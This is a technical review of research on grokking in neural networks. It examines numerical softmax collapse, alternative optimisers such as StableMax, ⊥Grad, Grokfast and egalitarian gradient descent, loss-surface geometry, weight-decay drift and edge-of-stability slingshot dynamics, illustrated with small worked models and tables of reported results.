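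The leftover entries push the weights in a direction that exact arithmetic would not produce. Each answer has its own row of weights in the output layer, and normally the updates to these rows sum to zero, so gradient descent leaves their average fixed. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that after collapse this average drifts in the opposite direction to the layer's average input. The drift makes that input grow, which speeds up the drift. The proof that this growth is exponential assumes an idealised geometry of the features late in training. In experiments, computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the loss spikes that tend to follow.

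Collapse can also stop generalisation. When Prieto and colleagues trained on 40 per cent of the addition table without weight decay, collapse began before test accuracy had improved. With more data, test accuracy started to rise but stopped rising when collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. In a run that was generalising, they removed the gradient for the correct answers from epoch 6,000 onwards, and learning stopped.

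Barron and colleagues made the most direct test by rewriting the loss calculation so that it never adds 1 to e⁻ᵐ before taking the logarithm. This leaves the loss mathematically unchanged, so any difference in training comes from rounding. On the task a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy with the standard calculation reached 61 per cent, then fell to 23 per cent when the margin hit the limit near step 1,250. With the corrected calculation, it kept rising to 85 per cent. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the correction raised mean final test accuracy from 94 to 100 per cent and made all five runs generalise sooner. Rounding can therefore halt, slow or reverse late generalisation, but it cannot explain why the corrected runs still generalised late.

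### A different softmax and a projected gradient

Before this correction, Prieto and colleagues had avoided collapse by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

They call the result StableMax. With two logits x and −x, softmax makes the correct answer e²ˣ times as probable as the wrong one, while StableMax makes it (x + 1)² times as probable. Softmax reaches the 32-bit limit when x is about 8.3, but StableMax doesn't reach the same ratio until x is 4,095.

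With StableMax and no weight decay, fully connected networks generalised late on tasks where the standard loss had left test accuracy at chance. Their weights grew substantially as they did so, so grokking does not require weights to shrink. But StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding. When Barron and colleagues tried it with weight decay, networks averaged 95.6 to 97.3 per cent test accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic, against 99.0 to 100 per cent with their exact correction. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, and the original claim concerned training without weight decay, so this is weak evidence against StableMax and not a failed replication.

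Prieto and colleagues' other remedy, ⊥Grad, leaves the loss alone and removes the part of the gradient that lies along the weights:

g⊥ = g − [(w·g)/(w·w)] w

The remaining gradient is perpendicular to the weights and, unless it is zero, still gives a direction that reduces the training loss. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with ⊥Grad reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. On addition, ⊥Grad also led to generalisation sooner than the best of several weight-decay strengths.

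The projection has a cost, which the two-weight model makes visible. At a = b = 0.5 the output is 0.25, the target is 1, and the gradient points exactly along the weights. The projected gradient is zero and training stops, with a loss of 0.28. Larger networks have far more directions available, but the method can still interfere with useful growth. Prieto and colleagues tried both remedies on standard image and text tasks:

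| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | WikiText-103 top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 59.98 | 69.33 | 60.48 |
| StableMax | 60.63 | 65.87 | 51.85 |
| ⊥Grad | 62.69 | 68.95 | 59.64 |

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* argues that updates at first go into scaling up the network's outputs, and that weight decay produces generalisation by opposing this growth until only movement perpendicular to the weights is left. The success of ⊥Grad on the grokking tasks fits this account. However, its projection also keeps the weights from growing much, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of update direction from the effect of weight size.

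Delayed generalisation under squared error is harder to explain this way. Outputs that overshoot their targets raise the loss, so scaling them up indefinitely does not keep reducing it, and there is no softmax to collapse. Yet shallow networks still grok with squared error and no regularisation, as Prieto and colleagues acknowledge. Output scaling may prolong the delay under cross-entropy, but delayed generalisation does not always require it.

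### Amplifying slow gradients

*Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that the gradient contains a fast-varying part that leads to memorising and a slow-varying part that leads to generalising. The method averages the last 100 gradients, multiplies the average by 5 and adds it to the current gradient. This makes a constant gradient six times as large and leaves one that alternates in sign unchanged. With Adam, multiplying every gradient by six would make almost no difference, because Adam's rescaling cancels it, but Grokfast still has an effect because it enlarges the slow part relative to the fast part. If the fast part is ten times the slow part, the slow part alone produces about 10 per cent of a full Adam step, and amplifying it sixfold raises this to about 51 per cent.

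They tested the filter on multiplication modulo 97 with a two-layer transformer, counting the steps to 95 per cent accuracy on unseen examples:

| Gradient | Steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 39,890 | 1 |
| Slow part added from the start | 2,940 | 13.6 |
| Slow part added after step 500 | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Slow part only, after step 500 | Did not converge | – |

The network had fitted its training data by about step 500, so the third row shows that changing the gradient during the plateau is enough to shorten it. The last row is evidence against a simple split of roles between the fast and slow parts of the gradient, since the slow part was not enough on its own.

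The headline fiftyfold speed-up was measured with both the filter and weight decay, against a baseline that had neither. The same weight decay without the filter made training unstable. Storing 100 gradients made each step take 2.4 times as long, so the speed-up in running time was only about 20-fold. A version of the filter that uses an exponential average needs only one extra copy of the weights. On handwritten digits, with a network set up to show grokking, this version cut the delay 22-fold and raised final accuracy from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

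### Equalising the directions

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, compare directions within a single gradient instead of gradients over time. A layer's gradient is a matrix, which can be written as a sum of perpendicular patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Their method sets all the nonzero singular values to 1, so each step moves the weights equally far along each of those patterns. Muon, an optimiser already used to train large language models, makes a similar change to an average of recent gradients.

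Test accuracy can stay flat for a long time in a linear model with two input features when one varies much less than the other. Each feature's variance s is the curvature of the loss in its direction, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error in that feature's weight by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps for s = 1 and in about 6,900 steps for s = 0.001. The model separates the training points early using the strong feature, but it still misclassifies test points until its large initial weight on the weak feature has decayed. Starting with a small weight on the weak feature makes the plateau much shorter.

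This fully explains a delay in a model simple enough to solve, without needing a saddle or a bad minimum, but it does not fully justify egalitarian gradient descent. The fast version in this analysis multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Egalitarian gradient descent would not do this here, because the gradient of a model with one output has only one singular value. It would change the gradient's length but not the imbalance between the features.

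The experiments used two-layer networks on modular addition and on sparse parity, where the task is to determine whether a few secret bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones. The table compares how many epochs the method and plain stochastic gradient descent take to reach 95 per cent accuracy.

| Task | Plain | Egalitarian | Speed-up in epochs | Speed-up in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
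| Addition modulo 79 | 10,099 | 222 | 45.5 | 10.6 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 5,392 | 116 | 46.5 | 14.4 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 3,293 | 62 | 53.1 | 10.8 |
| Parity of 2 bits in 400 | 7,873 | 109 | 72.2 | 14.5 |
| Parity of 3 bits in 100 | 1,784 | 115 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Parity of 4 bits in 50 | 5,273 | 254 | 20.7 | 5.0 |

A variant that needs less computation, because it only rescales each column of the gradient to length 1, took less running time on two of the three addition tasks but never reached 95 per cent on the four-bit parity task. Both versions change the size of the gradient as well as the balance between directions. Plain gradient descent slows down as the training gradient shrinks, while a gradient with its singular values fixed at 1 keeps its size throughout the plateau, so some of the gain may come from larger steps. Rescaling the whole gradient to a constant length, without changing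 its direction, would be a useful control.

### Whether a shorter delay reveals its cause

These experiments show that the delay depends on how the optimiser uses the gradient, since the time to generalise fell by a factor of ten or more while the architecture and data stayed the same. They cannot identify what causes the delay in an ordinary run, because reaching a generalising solution sooner shortens the delay whatever its cause.

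In the Grokfast experiments, the accelerated network took a different path from the original. Lee and colleagues found that, with their filter, the weights travelled a distance about 37 times shorter between fitting the training data and generalising, and ended about 16 times closer to their starting point. A direction that leads quickly to this nearer solution may not be the one that an unmodified network lacks while its test accuracy stays flat.

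The delay can also be removed without changing the gradient rule. Prieto and colleagues did this on modular addition by changing only how the network received its inputs. They gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of marking it with a 1 in a list of 113 positions. This made the table harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy then rose together without weight decay. If output scaling or slow directions cause the usual delay, their strength should also predict how long the plateau lasts in ordinary runs, where the gradient is unaltered.

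## Is the network trapped in a bad minimum or moving along a valley?

In an ordinary run the weights keep moving during the plateau, so explaining the delay requires knowing the shape of the training loss surface around them. Researchers describe that shape as a trap, a saddle or a valley.

A trapped network has reached a minimum that fits the training data but generalises badly, and it must cross a barrier of higher training loss to generalise well. At a saddle, the delay is the time the weights take to leave along a downhill direction. In a valley, the weights drift along the floor from settings that generalise badly to settings that generalise well.

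The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian should be clearly negative at a saddle, and about zero or higher at a bad minimum or on a valley floor. It cannot distinguish a bad minimum from a valley, because a bad minimum may also have flat directions. Distinguishing the two requires information about the route from the memorising weights to the generalising ones.

### Loss along a straight line

Notsawo and colleagues looked for barriers by plotting the loss along straight lines through weight space. They first trained a transformer on 30 per cent of the data. They then computed the training and test loss along a line that started at the weights just after the network had generalised and ran in the direction of the initial weights. The training loss had two minima on this line, but only one was also a minimum of the test loss. Lines drawn from the weights at many steps towards the final weights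 also showed two training minima and one test minimum. The researchers concluded that the network is in the bad minimum while it memorises and generalises when it escapes.

However, the loss can have a bump along the straight line between two points even when no barrier separates them. In the product model, (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both have zero loss. Halfway between them, at (5.5, 0.55), the output is 3.025 and the loss is ½ × 2.025², or about 2.05. That is about four times the loss at the origin, where the output is zero. The bump appears only because the straight line leaves the curved valley ab = 1, which connects the two points with zero loss all the way.

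To correct for differences in scale between parts of the network, they also rescaled each line's direction separately for each vector of weights, to match that vector's length. Unless all the rescaling factors are equal, the line no longer passes through the point it was originally aimed at. The second minimum may therefore lie at weights the network never had.

Other slices also make it hard to attribute the delay to the bump. With 80 per cent of the data, the plots again showed two training minima, although the network generalised much sooner. Plots along random directions showed no obstacles. Notsawo and colleagues warn that a plot in one or two dimensions discards almost all of the surface.

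The path the network took during training is more informative, since it leads from the memorising weights to the generalising ones. Training loss stayed near zero along most of this path and rose only in brief spikes, which were part of slingshots (recurring cycles of weight growth and sudden instability). There was no batch noise to push the weights over a barrier, so if the network was trapped, only the optimiser's instability could have got it out.

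### How negative is the smallest eigenvalue?

Notsawo and colleagues found that for most of the run the sharpness was large and the smallest eigenvalue was close to zero, becoming negative only during slingshots. Between slingshots the gradient almost vanished, and curvature was much higher in one direction than in the rest. This fits a valley better than a saddle. They also describe the network as crossing a valley of bad solutions, which is hard to reconcile with their account of an escape from a local minimum. An estimate near zero can also mean that the eigenvalue calculation stopped too early, so slight negative curvature remains possible.

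*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, a preprint by Xu (2026), reports much stronger negative curvature. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 303,000 weights to do addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, with shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. Training used AdamW on half of the examples, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512. The table gives means over three runs for each strength of weight decay. A task counts as generalised when its test accuracy first reaches 90 per cent.

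| Weight decay | Step at which addition generalised | Smallest eigenvalue, summed loss | Smallest eigenvalue, addition loss | Smallest eigenvalue, multiplication loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | −63.4 | −50.8 | −43.8 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | −35.7 | −21.2 | −33.8 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | −17.4 | −11.8 | −11.8 |
| 0 | Did not generalise | −49.5 | −53.8 | −40.7 |

The loss is the sum of the two tasks' cross-entropies, so its curvature is on a larger scale than that of a single-task loss. Xu writes that the runs "reach" these values, which suggests that they are the lowest in each run, not readings at a fixed step. A separate comparison in the middle of training has less extreme values. In one run with a decay of 1.0, the smallest eigenvalue at step 5,000 was −22.8 for addition and −35.0 for multiplication. By the time the first task generalised, its smallest eigenvalue had moved back towards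 zero, so the strong negative curvature occurred during the plateau, not at the generalising solution.

Xu interprets the plateau as a saddle that weight decay eventually pushes the network away from, and describes negative curvature as "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking. The runs without weight decay support the claim that it is not sufficient, since they had strong negative curvature and did not generalise within their step budgets. The experiments don't test whether it is necessary, because all twelve runs in the table had negative curvature. Linear regression, discussed below, refutes necessity as a general rule, because it can generalise late with no negative curvature.

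The network should also escape a saddle much faster than these runs generalised. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, a curvature of −17.4 multiplies the distance from the saddle by about 1.017 at every step. The distance grows a millionfold in about 800 steps, but the runs with that curvature took nearly 98,000 steps to generalise. AdamW should escape even sooner, because its steps shrink much less when the gradient is small. A single saddle could explain the delay only if its downward curvature was far weaker for most of the plateau than the table suggests.

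How negative the curvature becomes is also a poor guide to the delay when the number of tasks and the weight decay change. Xu trained similar networks on three tasks, the third being the sum of two squares. With a weight decay of 1.0, their smallest Hessian eigenvalues reached only −10 to −19, about the same as for two tasks with a decay of 0.1. The three-task networks nevertheless learned each task in 12,300 to 30,500 steps.

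Xu also suggests that the task with the more negative eigenvalue tends to generalise first. This was true in two of the three runs examined, but coin tosses would often do as well. Multiplication generalised first in all three runs, so always guessing multiplication would have been more accurate.

The two sets of eigenvalues may be compatible. Negative eigenvalues come only from the residual term, so a value of −63 in a network that has fitted its data requires either a temporary rise in its training errors or very strongly curved logits. If Xu's lowest values occur during instabilities, they agree with the negative values that Notsawo and colleagues found during slingshots. The training loss at the same steps would help to settle this.

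The sharpness at those steps also matters because Xu computed the values by power iteration on −H. Without a shift, this method returns the smallest eigenvalue only where the downward curvature is stronger than the upward curvature, which would be unusual for a network that has fitted its training data.

### How much of the movement lies in a few directions?

The path of the weights during training might also show a valley. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variance in the weights' positions over a run as possible. Notsawo and colleagues found that the first two components accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variance in their experiments, and took this as a sign that training happens in a low-dimensional space.

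Much of this concentration would appear even if the weights wandered at random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long random walk with many more dimensions than steps, component k holds a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61 per cent and the second 15 per cent, a total of 76 per cent. A random walk has no valley to follow and no preferred direction. Its path looks simple because each position differs only slightly from the one before, so slow changes over the whole walk dominate the variance.

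The observed 98 per cent is higher than the random-walk baseline, but a slight steady drift is enough to produce it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that a constant drift comes to dominate the first component of a long walk. Over 7,000 steps, a drift of about 6 per cent of the length of each random step raises the share of the first two components to 98 per cent. The baseline also depends on the choice of origin. Notsawo and colleagues measured positions from the final weights, and if they did not also subtract the average position, a pure random walk would give about 90 per cent. Their training had no batch noise, so the random walk serves only as a comparison, not as a model of the run.

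They also inferred that the network stays close to its initial behaviour for most of the run, because the cosine similarity between the weights at successive steps hardly changes. This is weak evidence, since with a learning rate of 0.0001 the weights at successive steps are nearly parallel even if thousands of steps take them a long way.

In a separate preprint on single tasks, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) compared the movement of a transformer's attention weights, which control how its input positions exchange information, with a random walk. One component held 68 to 83 per cent of the weights' variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline, so the movement was more directed than chance. Xu describes the plateau as confinement to this subspace followed by escape. But a nearly straight path does not imply confinement,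 because a steady drift along a valley would look the same.

Variance is also concentrated in networks that never generalise. In the three-task experiments, the first component held about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in the runs without weight decay, which never generalised, and about 50 to 55 per cent in the runs that generalised. A random walk would give a higher share than 50 to 55 per cent.

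The directions with the most movement may also matter little for test accuracy. In the multi-task experiments, Xu rebuilt the final network by adding only the largest components of its movement to its initial weights. The first three components held over 98 per cent of the squared movement, but a network rebuilt from them was no more accurate than chance. With a decay of 1.0, the two-task networks needed six or seven components to exceed 90 per cent accuracy on both tasks. Xu concludes that the large components belong to memorisation and that the generalising solution lies in the small remainder.

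The failure with three components may reflect the network's general fragility and not the special importance of the missing directions. A reconstruction that lacks 2 per cent of the squared movement has an error of √0.02, or about 14 per cent, of the movement's length. Even a 5 per cent error in length is enough to ruin the network. When Xu multiplied the whole movement by 0.95 and by 1.05, which leaves out no direction, accuracy again fell to chance.

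Changing the gradient during training is a better test of whether those directions matter. In one two-task run, Xu removed part of the gradient outside the main subspace. With nothing removed, the network generalised near step 14,000. Removing 7 per cent delayed this to about step 42,500, and with 10 to 25 per cent removed, the network had not generalised when training stopped at step 50,000. Removing the same share in random directions should have little effect, and in a related test, random projections did not delay generalisation. Movement outside the main directions therefore does seem to help. It is less certain that removing 10 per cent prevents generalisation, because a delay only slightly longer than the one at 7 per cent would run past step 50,000. Oddly, with 50 per cent removed, the network generalised near step 37,000.

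### Weight norm and the length of the delay

Principal components describe the path the weights took but don't explain what moved them. An influential early proposal was that weight decay pulls the weights towards a smaller norm, the length of the whole weight vector. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied this by minimising the training loss at each of many fixed norms and recording the resulting training and test losses. The training loss is high at small norms and near zero above some threshold, so its curve against the norm resembles an L. The test loss is lowest near a particular norm w_c and higher on either side, so its curve resembles a U.

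On this account, a network whose norm is above w_c quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. Its loss gradient then almost vanishes and weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. If decay of strength γ is the only force left, the norm after time t is w₀e^(−γt), where w₀ is the starting norm. It reaches w_c at

t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

so halving the decay doubles the delay but should not change how long fitting takes. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When they doubled the initial weights, the time to fit the training data was the same for all decay strengths from 0.03 to 1, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay. When they halved the initial weights instead, the network generalised quickly even without decay.

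Larger initial weights also produced delayed generalisation on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker than on arithmetic. For film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, the network fitted 1,000 training examples within 100 steps but began to generalise only near step 1,000. Keeping the weight norm small during training almost eliminated the delay on an arithmetic task. Changing the norm directly gives stronger evidence than a correlation between norm and test accuracy.

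The formula treats all shrinking as equally possible, but weights that fit the training data cannot shrink freely without losing the fit. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved what happens when the training loss keeps them on the floor of a valley. They consider very small steps, so that the weights w follow

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw

where L is the training loss and λ is the strength of weight decay. As λ approaches zero, the run separates into two phases. At first the weights follow almost the same path as they would without decay, until they reach the valley floor. Then, over times of order 1/λ, they drift along the floor in the direction that most reduces their norm.

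This drift can only follow directions in which the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. The loss gradient cancels the part of the weight-decay pull that points up the valley walls, leaving only the part along the valley floor. The proof tracks the point that training would reach from the current weights without decay. Moving down the loss gradient does not change this end point, so only decay can move it.

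The theorem requires a smooth loss and a training path that stays bounded without weight decay. Classification with cross-entropy violates the second condition once the network can separate the training data perfectly, because the weights can then grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover standard modular-addition experiments. It also assumes that every point on the valley floor is a local minimum and that the Hessian's positive eigenvalues stay away from zero. Because these assumptions exclude saddles, the theorem shows that a valley is enough to produce a long two-phase run, but it cannot establish that a plateau in a real run is a valley.

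### Drift in the product model

The product model makes the drift easy to calculate. Let the weights start at (10, 0.1) with λ = 0.001. With L = ½(ab − 1)², the weights follow

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b − λa and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a − λb

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b and subtracting cancels the loss terms, which leaves

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²)

So a² − b² = 99.99e^(−0.002t), which halves every 347 time units. Since ab stays very close to 1, we can use this difference to find both weights at any time.

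| Time | a | b | a² − b² | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 99.99 | 100.01 |
| 500 | 6.07 | 0.16 | 36.78 | 36.84 |
| 1,000 | 3.69 | 0.27 | 13.53 | 13.68 |
| 2,000 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 1.83 | 2.71 |
| 3,000 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 2.01 |

Fitting is far quicker. From (10, 0.5), where the output is 5 instead of 1, the error falls below 0.001 within 0.1 time units because the curvature across the valley is about 100. With a step size of 0.01, that takes about 10 steps, while a² − b² takes 34,700 steps to halve.

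The training loss never exceeds 0.0000005 during the drift. Decay holds the output slightly below 1, which makes the smallest eigenvalue positive, but this eigenvalue never exceeds 0.001. Both quantities therefore give almost no sign that the weights are moving.

This long drift does nothing for generalisation, because the network's output stays practically the same on every possible input.

### A valley with different functions along it

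The drift matters only if different points on the valley floor give the same outputs on the training data and different outputs elsewhere. Boursier and colleagues point out that linear regression with more weights than the data can determine already has this property. Suppose a model outputs ux₁ + vx₂ and its only training example has inputs (1, 0) and target 1. The model fits this example exactly when u = 1, whatever the value of v.

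Suppose the correct output is x₁, and training starts from u = 0 and v = 5 with a weight decay of 0.001. The training error falls tenfold in about 2.3 time units. The remaining error on the unseen input (1, 1) is then almost exactly v. Only weight decay reduces v, which takes about 2,300 time units to fall tenfold. The test error therefore stays high long after the model has fitted its training data.

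With a loss of ½(u − 1)², the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0 everywhere. The loss therefore has no saddle, bad minimum or negative curvature, and its Hessian does not change as the model generalises. This example shows that delayed generalisation does not always require negative curvature, though it may in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

The example also depends on the correct rule having small weights. If the rule were x₁ + 5x₂, the model would have the correct v from the start, and the same drift would slowly make the model worse. Boursier and colleagues accept that their theorem concerns optimisation and does not by itself imply any improvement on test data.

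In less trivial examples, the drift did lead to better solutions. One model, which could represent matrices up to rank 10, was trained to fill in a 20 × 20 table with a simple underlying pattern (a matrix of rank 3) and half its entries hidden. It fitted the visible entries by about time 1. From about time 100, all but three of its singular values began to shrink, and by time 10,000 it had recovered the original table. A network with 100 hidden units, fitted to 10 points from a simple curve, likewise reached nearly zero training loss by time 1 but did not approximate the curve well until about time 100,000.

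### Does the delay scale as a drift would?

Xu's two-task networks provide an independent check, although the theorem does not strictly cover them. If drift under weight decay sets the delay, the decay strength multiplied by the number of steps to generalisation should be constant. For addition, the product was nearly constant at about 8,100 with a decay of 0.5, 8,500 with 0.3, 9,000 with 0.2 and 9,800 with 0.1, but it rose to 13,300 with a decay of 1.0. Reducing the decay from 0.5 to 0.1 made generalisation take six times as long but only halved the size of the smallest eigenvalue. The delay therefore follows the decay strength more closely than it follows the depth of a supposed saddle.

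The small variation between runs is also hard to reconcile with a trap. If batch noise had to carry the weights over a barrier, the escape could happen at almost any time, and the standard deviation of the waiting times would typically be about as large as their mean. With a decay of 0.1, the three runs took 97,967 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3,172. Three runs are few, but such similar times suggest steady progress rather than a wait for a chance escape.

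The simple formula in *Omnigrok* does not explain the absolute length of these delays, though. With a learning rate of 0.001, unopposed decay over that many steps would shrink the weights more than 3,000-fold, and no network could keep its fit with weights that small. The loss gradient must therefore counteract most of the decay, as it does on a valley floor. The drift time then depends on the shape of the floor, which nobody has measured for these networks.

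Drift can have causes other than weight decay. Liu and colleagues saw test loss fall late without weight decay when predicting a property of molecules, although Boursier and colleagues later wrote that, to their knowledge, delayed generalisation in regression requires it. The networks that generalised late with StableMax and no weight decay did so while their weights grew, so something other than a shrinking norm must have moved them from memorising to generalising weights.

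## What do oscillations and loss spikes reveal?

The drift calculations assume steps so small that the weights never overshoot. In practice, optimisers take larger steps, and the training loss often oscillates or spikes long after the network has fitted its data. These spikes sometimes occur close to when generalisation begins, which led some researchers to suspect that instability helps cause it.

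### How much curvature a step size allows

Along one direction near a minimum x*, the loss is approximately ½h(x − x*)², where h is the curvature. The slope is h(x − x*), so a gradient descent step with learning rate η gives

xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηh)(xₜ − x*)

After t steps, the error is (1 − ηh)ᵗ times its starting value. If ηh is between 0 and 1, the weights approach the minimum from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, they jump across the minimum at every step but still get closer. Above 2, each jump is larger than the last and the iteration diverges. The stability limit is therefore h = 2/η, which is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. If h is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and the weights move away from the stationary point without oscillating, at any learning rate.

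*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with a quadratic loss that has curvatures of 20 and 1. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the error in the steeper direction by −0.8, so after 20 steps the error is about 1 per cent of its starting value. With a step size of 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the error grows 38-fold over the same 20 steps. The shallower direction converges in both cases.

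Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step, changes the sharpness limit. For standard momentum, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 at a learning rate of η = 0.01 and the common choice of β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum has a limit of about 136 at the same settings, so a sharpness of 250 would be stable with standard momentum but unstable with Nesterov momentum.

### The edge of stability

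Unlike a quadratic loss, a neural network's loss has curvature that changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 small images, using the full training set at every step and a very small step size. After a brief dip, sharpness rose throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening. In a larger image network, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to approximate continuous motion. The rise was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

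At a step size of 0.01, sharpness in the first network rose until it reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, with growing swings, as the quadratic calculation predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss kept falling over longer periods, with many short rises, while sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

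When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off near 300. At the edge of stability, sharpness therefore mostly reflects the step size. Two networks trained with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 could have sharpness near 200 and 100, whatever their test accuracy. Cohen and colleagues say that they do not claim any connection between sharpness and generalisation.

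Training can recover because the oscillation moves the weights towards flatter regions. Suppose the weights swing along the top eigenvector, reaching a distance x on either side of a midpoint. The loss averaged over the two sides is about ½Sx² higher than at the midpoint, where S is the sharpness there. Gradient steps reduce this extra loss partly by moving towards lower S, and this effect gets stronger as the swings get larger. It eventually outweighs progressive sharpening, and the swings die down.

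The cause of rising sharpness is less clear. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) assumes progressive sharpening without explaining its cause. In exploratory experiments, *Can Stability be Detrimental?* found no clear tendency for gradient steps to increase sharpness during instabilities. Training on random batches is even harder to describe, because sharpness doesn't settle at any fixed value.

### A spike in the product model

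The two-weight product model, L = ½(ab − 1)², shows how a spike changes the Hessian's eigenvalues. With a step size of 0.1, the sharpness limit is 20. Training starts at (a, b) = (5, 0.202), which is close to the valley floor but has a sharpness of about 25.

| Step | Output ab | Loss | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.00005 | 25.0 | −0.001 |
| 8 | 1.26 | 0.03 | 25.1 | −0.03 |
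| 12 | 2.31 | 0.86 | 25.3 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 5.10 | 8.42 | 23.8 | −2.47 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 0.03 | 13.0 | −0.05 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 12.8 | 0.00 |

At first, each step multiplies the error in the output by about −1.5, so the output alternates above and below 1. Each step also multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so a large error in either direction brings the weights closer in size. This lowers the sharpness, which drops below 20 at step 17, and the oscillation then dies out. The weights settle near (3.57, 0.28).

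The Hessian's smallest eigenvalue becomes clearly negative only while the error is large, because negative curvature comes from the residual term. The slingshots that Notsawo and colleagues observed also combine a negative smallest eigenvalue with a strongly fluctuating largest one. A negative eigenvalue at a spike is therefore weak evidence that the network had been stalled at a saddle.

The spike also halves the sharpness without improving the network. Like slow drift, it can raise test accuracy only if the flatter part of the valley contains a better function.

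Larger networks may benefit in this way. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* reports that the Hessian's top eigenvectors turn gradually as an instability builds, and suggests that this lets the weights explore new regions. In a network trained on images of clothing, cutting the learning rate to a fifth during an instability reversed the rotation. On standard benchmarks, higher learning rates improved generalisation only once they exceeded the stability limit. However, these experiments cover ordinary training, without a long plateau.

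### Why Adam has a different limit

With cross-entropy loss, plain gradient descent should become more stable once a network has fitted its data. Cohen and colleagues observed that sharpness falls late in such training, because confident predictions reduce the curvature. Adam behaves differently because it divides each weight's update by √v + ε, which shrinks along with the gradient.

Let P be the diagonal matrix of these divisors. If P changes slowly and we ignore momentum, a step multiplies a small error by I − ηP⁻¹H instead of I − ηH. Stability then requires the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian, P⁻¹H, to be below 2/η. Adam's momentum raises this limit to 38/η at the usual setting of 0.9, because Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up. Both limits apply to P⁻¹H, so the ordinary sharpness of a network trained with Adam, which is measured on H, cannot be compared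 with either.

A classifier with one weight w and one positive input x shows how ordinary curvature can fall while the curvature rescaled by Adam rises. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−wx)), and p is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The gradient has size x(1 − p) and the Hessian is x²p(1 − p), so the Hessian divided by the gradient's size is xp. As wx increases from 0 to 10, the Hessian falls about 5,500-fold, but this ratio doubles. The ratio equals the rescaled curvature if √v tracks the gradient's size and ε is negligible. A network's ordinary sharpness can therefore keep falling while Adam comes no closer to stability.

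In a deeper network, the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights take the place of x. They usually grow as the weights grow, and they appear twice in the Gauss-Newton term but only once in the gradient. The rescaled curvature should therefore rise with the weights until it reaches the limit. This is only a rough scaling argument, but it explains why a network might become unstable late in training under Adam but not under plain gradient descent.

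The constant ε stops the adaptive optimiser's divisor from shrinking to zero. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) analyse a simplified adaptive optimiser on a quadratic loss and find that it is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and η = 0.001, this threshold is 0.00002, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent. The adaptive optimiser may still converge above its threshold, but the guarantee no longer applies.

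### One slingshot cycle

Thilak and colleagues introduced the term "slingshot" for a cycle they found late in training with Adam. Their main example is a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights, trained on division modulo 97 without weight decay. It fitted the training data near step 300, and its test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. Between these points, and often afterwards, the same sequence repeated:

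1. The training loss is very low and the last layer's weights grow quickly. The features, which are the outputs of the earlier layers, hardly change.
2. The curvature along the optimiser's update rises sharply. The training loss spikes and the network misclassifies some examples that it had already learned.
3. The last layer's weights stop growing while the loss fluctuates. The features change rapidly during this phase.
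4. The loss settles at a low value and the weights start to grow again.

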